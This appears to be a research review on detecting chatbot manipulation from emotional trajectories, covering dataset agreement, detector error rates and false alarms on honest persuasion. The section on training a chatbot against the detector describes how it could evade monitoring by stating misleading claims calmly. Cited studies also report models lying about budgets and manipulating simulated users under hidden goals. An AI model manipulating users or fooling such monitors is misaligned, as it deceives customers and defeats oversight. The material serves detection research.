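| Disgust | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Fear | 0.33 | 0.16 |

Fear had the lowest score in both collections, so fear followed by relief is even harder to detect than relief alone. In the everyday dialogues, the models also mislabelled about 45 to 50 per cent of lines that contained a negation or an exclamation mark. The smoke-alarm chatbot's warning begins with a negation, "Please don't rely on that one."

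Some of these errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. Ben Khalifa and colleagues had four people relabel 200 lines from each of four collections and counted the original label as a fifth opinion. At least four of the five labels agreed for only 35 per cent of the lines, and most of those lines were neutral. When the researchers counted a model's answer as correct if it matched any of the human labels, eight models were correct between 70 and 97 per cent of the time. This standard is generous because the five labels can include several different emotions, yet the models still tended to miss fear and disgust.

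A detector could allow for ambiguity by giving each turn a probability for every emotion. It would then treat a message that might be either worried or neutral as weak evidence of a change in emotion.

Changes of emotion are also hard to recognize. Udayagiri, Chouhan and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an LLM*, compared GPT-4o-mini with a combination of small models on acted conversations. The small models scored 0.69 when a speaker's emotion stayed the same and 0.46 when it changed. GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.58 to 0.47. Newer models may do better, but a trajectory detector depends most on recognizing these changes.

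The researchers, who work for the contact-centre software company Five9, got better results by sending GPT-4o-mini only the turns the small models were unsure about. The combination scored 0.62 overall, compared with 0.60 for the small models and 0.54 for GPT-4o-mini. It cost about $82 per million turns, roughly half the price of using GPT-4o-mini for every turn.

### How errors build up

A modest error rate for single messages can make the trajectory unreliable. If software correctly labels 80 per cent of messages as warm or hostile, and its errors are independent, it has a 33 per cent chance of labelling five messages in a row correctly.

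Labelling errors affect the likelihood ratio even more. One wrong label in the middle of a steady run creates two false switches, so ordinary speakers will seem to switch much more often than they do. If the labels are 80 per cent accurate, four apparent switches in a row give a likelihood ratio of about 3.8 instead of 150. That is as weak as the evidence against the mediator. A detector that ignored labelling errors would still calculate 150 and greatly overstate the evidence.

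Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Software that misses a speaker's sarcasm once may miss it every time. That would make the whole conversation look warmer than it was, but it would create fewer false switches than independent errors would.

Errors can also spread from one turn to the next if software uses its earlier scores to interpret later messages. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a competition to estimate how American service workers felt from their essays and lists of feelings. In preliminary tests, the researchers replaced some of the workers' own ratings in the model's prompt with the model's estimates. The results were usually slightly worse, and the researchers suggest that errors may have accumulated. However, the workers wrote these texts over days rather than in one conversation.

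The winning entry used GPT-5. Its estimates correlated at 0.667 with people's own ratings of pleasantness, almost the same as in the two-week companion chatbot study. The correlation for intensity was 0.554, more than twice that study's figure. Most of this success came from people whose earlier ratings GPT-5 had been given as examples. A detector for an online shop usually won't have such ratings from customers.

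A separate task was to predict how a person's feelings would change next. Recent ratings predicted this better than the text did. A formula that used only the latest rating did nearly as well as the winning system, with correlations of 0.615 for changes in pleasantness and 0.670 for changes in intensity, against 0.675 and 0.683. The test was small. One likely reason for the result is that extreme moods tend to return towards normal. Since a fright can be expected to fade, the detector should focus on what the chatbot did to cause it and what it asked for next.

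### Languages and cultures

Accuracy varies widely between languages. Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) ran a competition, SemEval-2025 Task 11, to detect emotion in short texts in more than 30 languages. The best F1 scores were 0.93 for Hindi and 0.82 for English, but 0.39 for Swahili and 0.33 for Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique.

The texts also differed between languages. The Hindi sentences were made up by people asked to write emotional ones, and were probably easier to label than the news text used for Emakhuwa, so the gap exaggerates the effect of language. Even so, a detector that worked well in English could be close to useless in Swahili. *BRIGHTER* (2025), which covers 28 languages, also found that language models' results depended heavily on the wording and language of the prompt, so translating a detector's instructions could change its error rate.

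Translating users' messages into English wouldn't remove every difference in accuracy between countries. Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, gave six language models 5,250 descriptions of emotional events by people from 15 countries, all in English. GPT-4o identified the emotion correctly about three-quarters of the time overall, but only 62 per cent for events from China and Zambia. Telling a model to answer as someone from the writer's country didn't reliably help.

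The descriptions date from the 1990s, and the translations may have lost some of the emotion. Even so, the types of error matter for trajectories because models often mistook anger, disgust and shame for sadness. Software with this bias could record a negotiator who alternates between anger and disappointment as steadily sad.

Similar problems arise within one country. Li and colleagues found that readers identified an American writer's emotions slightly better when they shared the writer's age group, gender and race. Language models also improved marginally when given the writer's demographic details.

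### Reading persuasion inside a model

A developer can examine a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes a conversation, instead of using emotion scores. A probe is a simple formula that uses activations to estimate something about the text. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained a probe to estimate whether persuasion had succeeded. They used roughly 100 successful and 100 unsuccessful dialogues written by GPT-4o, and read the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model.

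They then tested the probe on conversations, averaging about 20 turns, in which one person asked another to donate to charity. The probe best separated success from failure at turns 8, 10 and 12, near the middle, when people usually revealed whether they would donate. In synthetic dialogues, which typically had 10 turns, it did so in the last one or two turns because the simulated listener stayed sceptical until then. At the second-to-last turn, the probe separated the two outcomes perfectly.

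A detector trained on synthetic dialogues could therefore learn to rely on evidence at the end and miss the important part of a human conversation. During a live conversation, it would also have no way to identify the last turn.

The probes also made mistakes about tone. In one conversation, someone clearly refused to donate, but the estimated chance of persuasion jumped when the two people exchanged closing remarks such as "Have a nice day!" Another probe estimated how agreeable someone was, and its estimate fell sharply when the person asked a clarifying question. A detector could therefore misclassify polite users of a manipulative chatbot as persuaded and curious ones as resistant.

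Jaipersaud and colleagues measured successful persuasion, which includes honest appeals that lead to a donation, so their probe isn't a manipulation detector. They also had GPT-4.1 write extra examples of failed persuasion to balance the test sets, so some of the probe's apparent accuracy could come from differences between human and machine writing.

Probes are still attractive for monitoring because they add almost no computation once a model has processed the text. An outside monitor usually can't access a commercial chatbot's activations, but it can run the transcript through its own open model, much as the researchers did.

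### Tracking belief instead of emotion

If the main concern is the effect on the user, software could track the user's beliefs. For *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people how strongly they agreed with a claim before a conversation with GPT-5, after each of GPT-5's messages, and at the end. Most of the conversations analysed had four turns.

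Beliefs in the study followed two broad patterns. In one group of 44 people, they moved by about 4 points out of 100 on average. In the other group of 40, they moved by about 44 points, mostly early on, and then partly reversed. A detector run only at the end would have missed the peak and flagged the change too late.

In an analysis that accounted for people's initial beliefs, GPT-5 used more emotional language with those whose beliefs changed a lot. But a separate analysis of 32 people found no clear relationship between emotional language and the size of the change. Neither result shows that emotion caused people to change their minds.

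Asking for a rating after every message would make most chatbots too tedious to use, and the researchers warn that it may alter people's answers. The timing of a change in belief might help reveal manipulation, though the change alone wouldn't. The case for manipulation is stronger if someone's belief jumps right after a frightening message with no new information than if it jumps after a relevant fact.

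To estimate people's beliefs without asking them, a detector needs a model of how people respond, and language models can be bad at simulating those responses. Moore and colleagues tested a persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. Two simulated listeners based on ordinary prompting changed their beliefs more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. Among six persuaders, the repetitive one ranked second with one of these listeners and first with the other.

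The researchers also built a listener that kept explicit probabilities for the claim and related beliefs and updated them after each message. With this listener, the repetitive persuader came last. They didn't test repetition alone on people, but it seems very unlikely to beat five advanced language models. A detector trained on conversations with easily swayed listeners could learn patterns of giving in that real users seldom show.

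### When length stands in for manipulation

If the manipulative conversations in a training set are longer than the honest ones, a detector can score well by learning to flag long conversations. In the tests on scam conversations, for example, a formula that used only the number of rounds came within about six percentage points of the best model.

Emotional features, such as the number of mood switches, can depend on the length of the conversation. For example, an ordinary speaker who switches mood with probability 0.2 at each opportunity will average two switches in 10 opportunities and eight in 40. A manipulative chatbot that switches with probability 0.7 will average seven in 10. A detector that flagged any conversation with seven or more switches would therefore flag many long, innocent ones.

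Dividing the number of switches by the number of opportunities removes most of this bias, but short conversations still produce extreme rates by chance. The same ordinary speaker has an 18 per cent chance of switching at least half the time in four opportunities, and about a 0.3 per cent chance in 20. A fixed limit on the rate of switching would therefore flag too many short conversations.

*EmoTrace* (2026), a study of psychological support dialogues, uses another method to compare trajectories of different lengths. It gives each of a person's messages a position between 0 and 1:

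t = (i − 1) / (N − 1)

Here, i is the number of the message and N is the total. The third of five messages and the eleventh of 21 are both at 0.5, or halfway. The researchers then drew a smooth curve through the emotion scores and took 20 evenly spaced points from it.

This works for comparing finished conversations, but not for live detection, because N isn't known until the conversation ends. It also makes a person's five messages look like 20 measurements, though the software filled in most of them. A scare that lasts one message also takes up much more of the curve in a short conversation than in a long one.

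A developer can check whether a detector relies on conversation length by comparing it with one that uses only the number of turns. If the full detector does little better, its emotional features aren't contributing much. The developer can also compare manipulative and honest conversations of equal length, cutting them off at the same turn so that the detector can't use goodbyes and final decisions to tell them apart.

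### Training a chatbot against the detector

A detector may stop working if developers use it to train the chatbot. Suppose a shop trains its sales chatbot by adding points for each sale and subtracting points each time the detector flags it. The chatbot could lose fewer points by no longer manipulating customers, or by manipulating them without the emotional tone that triggers the detector.

For example, the chatbot could replace "you would be asleep" with "Units of this age have been associated with undetected overnight fires." The second version sounds calmer but is just as misleading if the alarm has years left. The chatbot could also ask, "What would happen if it failed during the night?" and let the customer think of the frightening answer.

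This prediction is based on how reward-based training works, not on an experiment. It is plausible because a model trained only to get low prices learned to make false claims about its budget without being told to. The shop could also accidentally select a chatbot that manipulates in a flat tone, by keeping whichever version had good sales and few flags.

The detector might still do some good. If sudden emotional swings make people more compliant, a chatbot that stopped causing them would lose some influence. But it might lose little if it switched to calmly stating invented statistics, given how well facts worked in political conversations.

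Developers can make evasion harder by reserving at least one detector for checks and keeping it out of training. If the detector used in training raises fewer flags but the separate one doesn't, the chatbot has probably learned to avoid the signals the first one relies on. A detector should also keep tracking the emotions in the user's messages, which the chatbot can't rewrite. A calmly worded warning might get past a check on the chatbot's tone, but the user may still reply, "That's horrible, I had no idea."

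## Measured error rates of manipulation detectors

Most detectors with published error rates are language models that classify a finished conversation as manipulative or not. Researchers test each detector on conversations that people have labelled and count how often its classifications differ from the labels. The labellers may sometimes be wrong, so some "false alarms" may not be mistakes.

### How often labellers agree

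The best-known collection, *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), contains 4,000 film dialogues labeled by 17 students, with three students labeling each dialogue. *CLAIM* (Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues, 2025) uses transcripts from American courts and courtroom television shows. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) uses the reality show *Survivor*, and *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses unscripted talk from web videos. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) uses conversations between a chatbot and a user, written by language models.

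The table shows how much labellers agreed on whether a conversation was manipulative, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The studies calculated agreement in slightly different ways, so small differences between them don't mean much.

| Material | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Courts and courtroom shows | 0.68 |
| Simulated chatbot conversations | 0.61 |
| Films | 0.60 |
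| Web videos | 0.52 |
| Reality show | 0.43 |

Agreement on particular tactics was lower. In the simulated chatbot conversations, it was 0.40 for stirring up fear, 0.24 for emotional blackmail and 0.23 for guilt-tripping. The figure for emotional blackmail is misleading, because this measure can be low when nearly every answer is "no", even if people rarely disagree. A measure less affected by this problem gave 0.76 for emotional blackmail but only 0.36 for guilt-tripping, so people really did disagree about guilt-tripping, which is one of the first things an emotion-based detector might look for.

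Raters agree more when the question is narrower. When De Freitas and colleagues had two people judge companion apps' replies to a goodbye, agreement ranged from 0.91 to 1 across the six apps. The raters knew that the user wanted to leave. *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026) reports agreement of only 0.11 on sycophancy among its three researchers, who judged 24 chatbot outputs from creative sessions. They saw sycophancy in almost every output, which lowers the score in the same artificial way, but they also disagreed about how much agreeableness was too much.

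Labels that seem more concrete can also be wrong. In the chat logs of 19 people harmed by chatbots, a language model marked 133 messages as expressing a user's violent thoughts. Moore and colleagues checked them all and confirmed only 82.

With this much disagreement, it helps if users can see why a detector flagged something. Smith and colleagues designed an interface that highlights the suspicious wording in a reply and explains in one sentence how it might be manipulative, so users can decide whether the detector is mistaken.

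### Results on film dialogues

Manipulation is uncommon even in films, so Wang and colleagues searched the scripts for likely examples, using a list of phrases such as "you are too sensitive" and a classifier trained to find manipulative dialogue. Many of the dialogues that turned out not to be manipulative had therefore looked suspicious, so a detector would probably raise fewer false alarms on everyday conversation.

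In another way, the test was easier than real monitoring. The most widely used version of the collection contains only the 2,915 dialogues on which all three labellers agreed, leaving out more than a quarter of the total. The table shows results on this version's test set.

| Detector | Manipulative dialogues caught | Other dialogues wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no examples | 272 of 399 (68%) | 73 of 184 (40%) |
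| GPT-4 Turbo, three examples | 316 of 399 (79%) | 78 of 184 (42%) |
| Llama-2-13B, no examples | 398 of 399 (over 99%) | 176 of 184 (96%) |

Llama-2-13B flagged almost every dialogue as manipulative, so its near-perfect sensitivity is no evidence that it can recognise manipulation. GPT-4 Turbo was better at distinguishing manipulative dialogues from others, but without examples it classified only 66 per cent correctly. Flagging every dialogue would have achieved 68 per cent accuracy, because 68 per cent of the dialogues were manipulative. When shown three labelled examples, GPT-4 Turbo caught 44 more manipulative dialogues but raised five more false alarms.

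Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT models tended to mislabel general nastiness, such as swearing, as manipulation. A detector that makes this error would tend to wrongly flag people who are rude but honest, and to miss manipulators who are polite.

About 79 per cent of the dialogues that GPT-4 Turbo flagged in the test without examples were manipulative. That precision depended on manipulation being common in the test. While building the collection, the researchers had also run GPT-4 Turbo on the full set of film conversations, where manipulation was much rarer. They checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged and judged only 464 (34 per cent) to be manipulative.

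### Newer models

Gao and colleagues tested models from 2025 on the same collection, using a different random sample of 403 manipulative dialogues and 180 others. They also trained several small models on the film dialogues and on extra examples written by a larger model. The rates below are calculated from the precision, sensitivity and error counts they published.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
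|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99% | 82% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 96% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 64% |
| MiniCPM3-4B, trained | 90% | 47% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, trained | 86% | 44% |

The newer general-purpose models missed far less manipulation than GPT-4 Turbo, but they also wrongly flagged most of the non-manipulative dialogues. Detectors can be compared by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the sensitivity, which gives zero for a detector that flags at random. GPT-4 Turbo without examples and Claude Haiku 4.5 both scored about 28 percentage points, while GPT-5 Chat scored only 16. So the newer models were mainly more likely to flag any dialogue, not better at telling manipulative dialogues from the rest. Differences in the prompts and test dialogues could explain some of this, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

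Training on the collection made more difference than using a newer model. The two trained models in the table scored 42 and 43 points. But Wang and colleagues had already trained Llama-2-13B on their film dialogues in 2024, and its published results work out at about 46 points, with a sensitivity of 84 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 38 per cent. There is little sign of progress on this test in two years. Training also helped on the simulated chatbot conversations. A small model trained on them did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Contro and colleagues considered neither reliable enough for real-world oversight.

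A detector's error rates can vary greatly between kinds of conversation. GPT-5 Chat's false-alarm rate was about 85 per cent on the web videos but only about 5 per cent on the courtroom transcripts, where it missed more than half of the manipulative conversations. Courtroom language is more formal, which may have made manipulation harder to detect and made honest arguments look less manipulative.

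Phi-3.5-Mini did much better after training on each kind of material. It caught 83 per cent of the manipulative web-video conversations with a false-alarm rate of 23 per cent, and 80 per cent of the manipulative courtroom conversations with a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent. The courtroom result is the best, but the courtroom collection mixes Supreme Court transcripts with staged television. If manipulation is more common in the television transcripts, a model could do well partly by recognizing a transcript's source.

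### Adding context

Several researchers have tried to improve detectors by making them analyse the speakers before judging the dialogue. Ma, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, had GPT-4 summarize what each film character was trying to achieve, then judge the dialogue using those summaries. Compared with asking GPT-4 directly, this reduced missed manipulative dialogues from 187 to 130 but increased false alarms from 96 to 110.

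Adding the summaries cut the share of manipulative dialogues that GPT-4 missed from 31 to 21 per cent, but raised the share of other dialogues it wrongly flagged from about 36 to 41 per cent. Ma and colleagues consider this a good trade because they want to catch psychological abuse early. They also started from the view that misses were the bigger problem, since GPT-4 without the summaries made about twice as many misses as false alarms. However, the sample contained more than twice as many manipulative dialogues as others, so misses outnumbered false alarms even though GPT-4 had the lower error rate on manipulative dialogues.

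The courtroom study also used summaries of each speaker's intentions, but passed them to a group of AI agents with separate jobs, such as identifying the manipulator and collecting evidence. This system had a sensitivity of 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a model given five examples, and a false-alarm rate of about 41 per cent, compared with about 46 per cent.

That fall amounts to only about three conversations, so it could easily be due to chance. Sheshanarayana and colleagues had also trained their agents, but not the comparison model, on courtroom dialogues, so the training may have caused it. When they used the summaries of intent alone, the false-alarm rate was lower still, at about 34 per cent, but sensitivity dropped to 67 per cent.

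SELF-PERCEPT prompts a model in two steps. The model first lists what each person says and does, including any contradictions between words and behaviour. It then infers their attitudes and names any manipulative tactics. Scores are low because naming the right tactics out of 11 is much harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict. On 220 conversations from *Survivor*, 31 per cent of the tactics GPT-4o named using SELF-PERCEPT were correct, compared with 21 per cent using ordinary step-by-step reasoning. However, it found 20 per cent of the tactics actually present, down from 32 per cent.

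These results show a trade-off between the two kinds of error, although Khanna and colleagues say that their method reduces both. On the film dialogues, both measures were slightly worse than with step-by-step reasoning. The study's F1 score for *Survivor*, 0.37, is also higher than both the precision and the recall it combines. That can't happen if the researchers averaged all three in the same way, so the claimed overall improvement needs checking.

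### Emotion as an input

Wang and colleagues used an emotion classifier to find the dominant emotion in each film dialogue. Manipulative and non-manipulative dialogues had a similar mix of emotions, with joy and anger the most common in both. The researchers concluded that classifying emotion isn't enough to tell them apart.

This is strong evidence against a detector that looks only for negative emotion, but it leaves open whether the order of emotions would help. The classifier gave each dialogue a single label, so it would miss the change from alarm to reassurance in the smoke-alarm conversation. The collection is also poorly suited to studying trajectories, because its dialogues average only 6.5 remarks, or about three per character. Those in the web-video collection average fewer than four turns in total.

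The closest test of what emotional information adds comes from a related task, predicting whether a discussion will turn toxic. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) had a language model summarize how a discussion was developing on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then make that prediction. Removing sentiment and tone from the instructions for the summary lowered the share of toxic discussions that the model caught from about 86 to 77 per cent. It also lowered precision, the share of the model's toxic predictions that were correct, from about 95 to 90 per cent. Removing either of two other parts of the instructions made no statistically significant difference.

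Emotional tone can therefore help software predict how a conversation will develop, but it should help more with toxicity than with manipulation. A hostile tone is a large part of what makes a discussion toxic, whereas a manipulative chatbot can be calm or charming.

Emotional wording can also cause false alarms. Gao and colleagues describe one model that flagged guilt induction and an emotional appeal in a casual exchange about a visit. Human labellers had found no manipulation in the exchange, and a model trained with the researchers' own method also found none.

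### When tactics appear in a conversation

A detector is more useful if it can warn someone before they agree to anything. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on when to expect each tactic. It tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 1,000 scenarios such as choosing a pension investment. Each model had a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. The model talked for four turns to a user played by GPT-4o, writing its private reasoning before each reply.

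GPT-4o also acted as the judge. It read the replies and the private reasoning, then scored each of 15 manipulative tactics from 0 to 10. Vague answers and agreement with the user's mistaken beliefs tended to come early. Invented facts and false claims of authority came mostly in the middle. Dependency (encouraging the user to rely only on the AI) and emotional blackmail (using fear of terrible consequences to make someone give in) came mainly in later turns.

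If real conversations follow this pattern, a detector that responds only to emotional pressure will often warn people late. By then, the chatbot may already have given them false information and changed how they see the decision. Checking facts and flagging evasive answers could provide an earlier warning, which emotional pressure could later confirm.

The pattern may not be general, though. In the scam calls that Wood and colleagues analysed, fear was concentrated in the explanation of the pretext, well before the request for money. The simulated conversations were also all the same length, so the study can't show whether emotional tactics appear after a certain number of turns or shortly before the end. A warning at the fourth turn would be early in a 40-turn conversation.

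The late tactics seemed to be among the most effective. Emotional blackmail and dependency correlated most strongly with a loss of independent judgement in the simulated user (−0.81 and −0.73 with a score for resistance). But the same judge scored both the tactics and the resistance, and the simulated user's instructions included a 30 to 60 per cent chance of wavering whenever the AI targeted a weakness. Among the real people who discussed policy with Gemini, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less movement towards the chatbot's position.

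The judge's scores are themselves uncertain. The judge was instructed not to give a zero lightly, and its instructions listed "one extra empathetic sentence" as a possible sign of manipulation. After Yue and colleagues adjusted for differences in how strictly people scored, the judge's totals correlated at 0.459 with human scores on 1,680 conversations, so the two sets of scores shared only about a fifth of their variation.

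The study also found that models responded differently when their aim was changed. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to push users harder towards an outcome raised its dependency score by 0.70 and its emotional blackmail score by 0.36. Telling it to respect users' autonomy lowered the scores by 1.41 and 1.03. The same changes had almost no effect on how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4. Emotional tactics might therefore reveal a harmful aim in one model but not in another.

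### What the test conversations lack

Most of these collections come from fiction, television or simulation. The web videos are unscripted, but they record people talking to each other, not to a chatbot. In the simulated chatbot conversations, one model wrote both sides, so there was no real user who could hide feelings or lose money.

The collections also don't record whether anyone changed their mind, and Shen and colleagues found that a verdict of manipulation is a poor guide to whether someone did.

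The most serious gap in measuring false alarms is the shortage of honest but emotional persuasion. Contro and colleagues told some of their models to manipulate the user, some only to be persuasive and some to be helpful. Labellers judged 84 per cent of the conversations in the first group manipulative, 75 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third. Only about a quarter of the persuasive conversations could therefore be used as examples of legitimate persuasion, and most of the other non-manipulative conversations came from a chatbot that wasn't trying to persuade anyone. A detector could score well on such a dataset by flagging any chatbot that argued for something.

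Some labels may also count honest persuasion as manipulation. The film study's list of manipulative techniques includes "charm, emotional appeal, or logical reasoning" used to make someone lower their defences. A doctor who persuades a nervous patient to accept treatment by reasoning with them could fit that description. Some of the students also reported that long labelling sessions made them too quick to see manipulation.

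Two projects have started to address the gap. Kandala, Manchanda and colleagues (2026), in *EchoGuard*, plan to include assertive but non-manipulative conversations in a trial of software that helps people recognize manipulation, so that they can measure false alarms. They have published the design but no results. Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025), in *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, generated 630 conversations to test whether software can distinguish product recommendations the user asked for from unsolicited ones. This brings ordinary selling into the comparison, but a recommendation the user asked for can still be dishonest, as when a customer asks which smoke alarm to buy and gets a false warning about the one he has.

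## False alarms on legitimate persuasion

No published study appears to have measured how often a detector that relies on emotional trajectory flags legitimate persuasion. The nearest figure comes from Adnan and colleagues, whose scam detector wrongly flagged 4 of 150 ordinary chats, or 2.7 per cent. With so few chats, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.0 to 6.7 per cent. All four false alarms were wrong-number exchanges, so the result is weak evidence of how often the detector would flag an honest but emotional appeal.

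Detecting manipulation from emotional trajectory is likely to produce many false alarms, because honest persuaders often frighten or sadden people before offering them a way out. Researchers in some fields recommend this approach.

### Fear and hope in health messages

Robin Nabi's *Emotional Flow in Persuasive Health Messages* (2015) introduced the term "emotional flow" for the way a person's emotions change during a health message. Nabi argued that campaigners could make their messages more effective by planning these changes. A typical message gives a warning and then advice, which can take people from fear to hope.

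Siegenthaler, Ort and Fahr (2021), in *The influence of valence shifts in fear appeals on message processing*, recorded such a change second by second. They recruited 252 people at a Swiss university to watch a two-minute video about stress at work. Every version began with a frightening part and then gave advice, such as getting more sleep and silencing the phone. Some versions set the advice to cheerful music and bright colours, while others kept the mood dark. Participants moved a slider between 0 (unpleasant) and 100 (pleasant) as they watched.

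Ratings rose by an average of 14.5 points from the first part to the second in the cheerful versions, and by 2.4 points in the dark ones. The small rise in the dark versions may mean that useful advice brings a little relief even when the film-makers try to prevent it. The cheerful versions did not directly make people more likely to say they would follow the advice. But among people under a lot of stress, a larger rise in mood went with more confidence in the advice, which went with a stronger intention to follow it.

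Peinado and Nabi (2024), in *Emotional shifts in health messages as a strategy for generating talk*, tested messages about texting while driving on 333 students. According to Scherer, in *Lessons learned*, one message showed a young woman crashing as she answered a text, another showed her pulling over before she answered, and two showed both scenes, in opposite orders. The messages with both scenes produced more intense emotion and deeper thought about the content, which strengthened students' intentions to avoid texting at the wheel and reduced the texting they reported a week later.

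In the experiments with police whistles and fake parking tickets, a sudden change of emotion seemed to make people think less about a request, but here it seemed to make them think more. This is a serious problem for a trajectory detector, because software that records only the change can't distinguish between the two effects.

Changes of emotion don't always help honest persuaders. In *Emotional Flow in Vaccine Communication*, Lee, Martinez and Bolls (2026) showed 86 students four videos about COVID-19 vaccination. Two combined hope with a warning about what students stood to lose, and two were positive throughout. The mixed videos held attention better, judging by the students' heart rates, but also made them more sceptical (2.82 out of 7, against 2.15). Support for the university's vaccine requirement was slightly lower after the mixed videos (5.63, against 5.85). *Awesome, Awful* (2024)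 found that environmental messages with a sequence of emotions won no more support for policies than static ones.

A doctor's urgent warning can be even closer to the smoke-alarm conversation. A doctor might tell a patient, "I don't like the look of that mole. If it's melanoma, leaving it could kill you. But when we catch it early we can usually cure it. Can you come in on Thursday so I can take it off?" In four sentences, the doctor has gone from alarm to reassurance to a request with a deadline.

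Doctors and health campaigners have good reason to use fear, because it often works. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to fear*, pooled results from 248 groups, with 27,372 people. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. That figure doesn't measure how often doctors use fear, but anyone building a detector for medical chatbots should expect many honest messages that frighten people.

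### Charity appeals and counselling

Charity appeals can follow a similar course. For *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,285 people for 1,017 online chats. In each chat, one randomly chosen person tried to persuade the other to give part of their pay for the task to Save the Children. The persuaders received tips and example sentences, while the others knew only that they would be discussing a charity. In 545 chats (54 per cent), the person being persuaded donated real money.

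The researchers labelled each sentence in 300 of the chats. Persuaders tended to establish the charity's credentials first, appeal to emotion around the middle and explain how to donate towards the end. In one chat, the persuader mentions that violence in Syria reportedly killed or injured 1,000 children in two months, and the other person replies that it must be terrible to grow up in a war zone. The persuader then asks for a donation, and both happily agree to give 30 cents each. Like the smoke-alarm customer, the donor goes from interest to distress to satisfaction.

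Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, had three language models label all 10,600 of the persuaders' messages. Threats, pressure and urgency together made up only 0.2 per cent of the messages, so a detector that looked for these would not flag most of the chats. Guilt was more common, but the models' labels for it were inconsistent. One model labelled it in 104 chats and the others in 35 and 36, and only 16 chats were labelled by all three.

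If all the chats were legitimate, a detector that flagged guilt would have a false-alarm rate of about 10 per cent with the first model and 3.5 per cent with either of the others. But some of the persuaders may have been manipulative. Only 42 per cent of them donated anything themselves, and the labels don't show whether those who promised to match a donation kept their word.

In the first model's results, people donated in 32.7 per cent of the chats that contained guilt and 56.0 per cent of the rest. Persuaders may have turned to guilt because the other person was already refusing. Donors also sounded more positive than non-donors, so a more positive mood around the time someone agrees is normal in a successful appeal and only weak evidence of manufactured relief.

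In counselling, a client's distress may deepen because the counsellor is doing a good job. *EmoTrace*, which divides the emotional course of a support conversation into three stages, criticises another chatbot for reassuring a client before properly exploring how they feel. Its own chatbot doesn't hurry to explain or intervene. One case study can't establish which approach helps people more, but a detector that treated deepening distress as a warning sign would favour the chatbot that *EmoTrace* criticises.

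Some of these conversations might not count as false alarms, depending on who labels them. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) lists 42 persuasion strategies and classifies 31 as acceptable, including appeals to fear, guilt and anger, and 11 as coercive or distorting. Yue and colleagues told their judge that one extra sympathetic sentence could be manipulation. Flagging the doctor would be a mistake by the first standard but might be correct by the second.

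### How a low base rate affects precision

When manipulation is rare, even a fairly accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms. If s is sensitivity, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate, then:

Precision = (s × b) / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

The top line is the share of all conversations that the detector flags correctly, and the bottom line is the share that it flags, correctly or not.

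Suppose a detector has the error rates that GPT-4 Turbo had on film dialogues, with a sensitivity of 68 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 40 per cent. It monitors 100,000 conversations, of which 1 per cent are manipulative. It catches 680 of the 1,000 manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 39,600 of the other 99,000, so only 1.7 per cent of its flags are correct. Raising its sensitivity to 100 per cent would increase that share to only 2.5 per cent, because the 39,600 false alarms would remain.

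For half the flags to be right, there must be as many correct flags as false ones, so f must equal s × b / (1 − b). The table shows the false-alarm rate this requires if sensitivity stays at 68 per cent.

| Base rate | Precision with 40% false alarms | False-alarm rate for half the flags to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 7.6% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.07% |

A false-alarm rate of 40 per cent is probably too pessimistic for everyday conversation. Adnan and colleagues' scam detector had a false-alarm rate of 2.7 per cent and a sensitivity of 98 per cent. At a base rate of 1 per cent, about 27 per cent of its flags would be correct, but its false-alarm rate is uncertain enough that this figure could be anywhere from 13 to 50 per cent.

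Nobody knows the base rate of manipulation by chatbots, and it probably varies widely between products. When De Freitas and colleagues said goodbye to five companion apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of the replies were manipulative. At that base rate, about half the flags would be right even with the film detector's error rates. On Flourish, where they found no manipulative replies, every flag would have been wrong. A company therefore can't assume that a detector's precision on one product will hold on another.

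### Ways to reduce false alarms

A detector could ignore emotional changes unless a request soon follows. That would avoid many false alarms on counselling, where the client may feel better without the counsellor asking for anything. It would prevent few false alarms on doctors and charities, whose honest appeals usually end in a request. The detector would also miss manipulation that aims only to change beliefs, and scams in which a human takes over from the AI before anyone mentions money. A chatbot could evade the rule by delaying its request, but it might lose some influence, since the effect of fear-then-relief seems to wear off within minutes.

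Comparing speakers with their own usual tone would reduce false alarms about people whose work is emotional. A cancer doctor gives frightening news every week, and a firm but fair mediator praises and rebukes people all day, so neither would stand out from their own record. However, a chatbot that manipulates everyone wouldn't stand out either. An honest chatbot might also depart from its usual tone in a real emergency, which would raise a false alarm at a particularly bad time.

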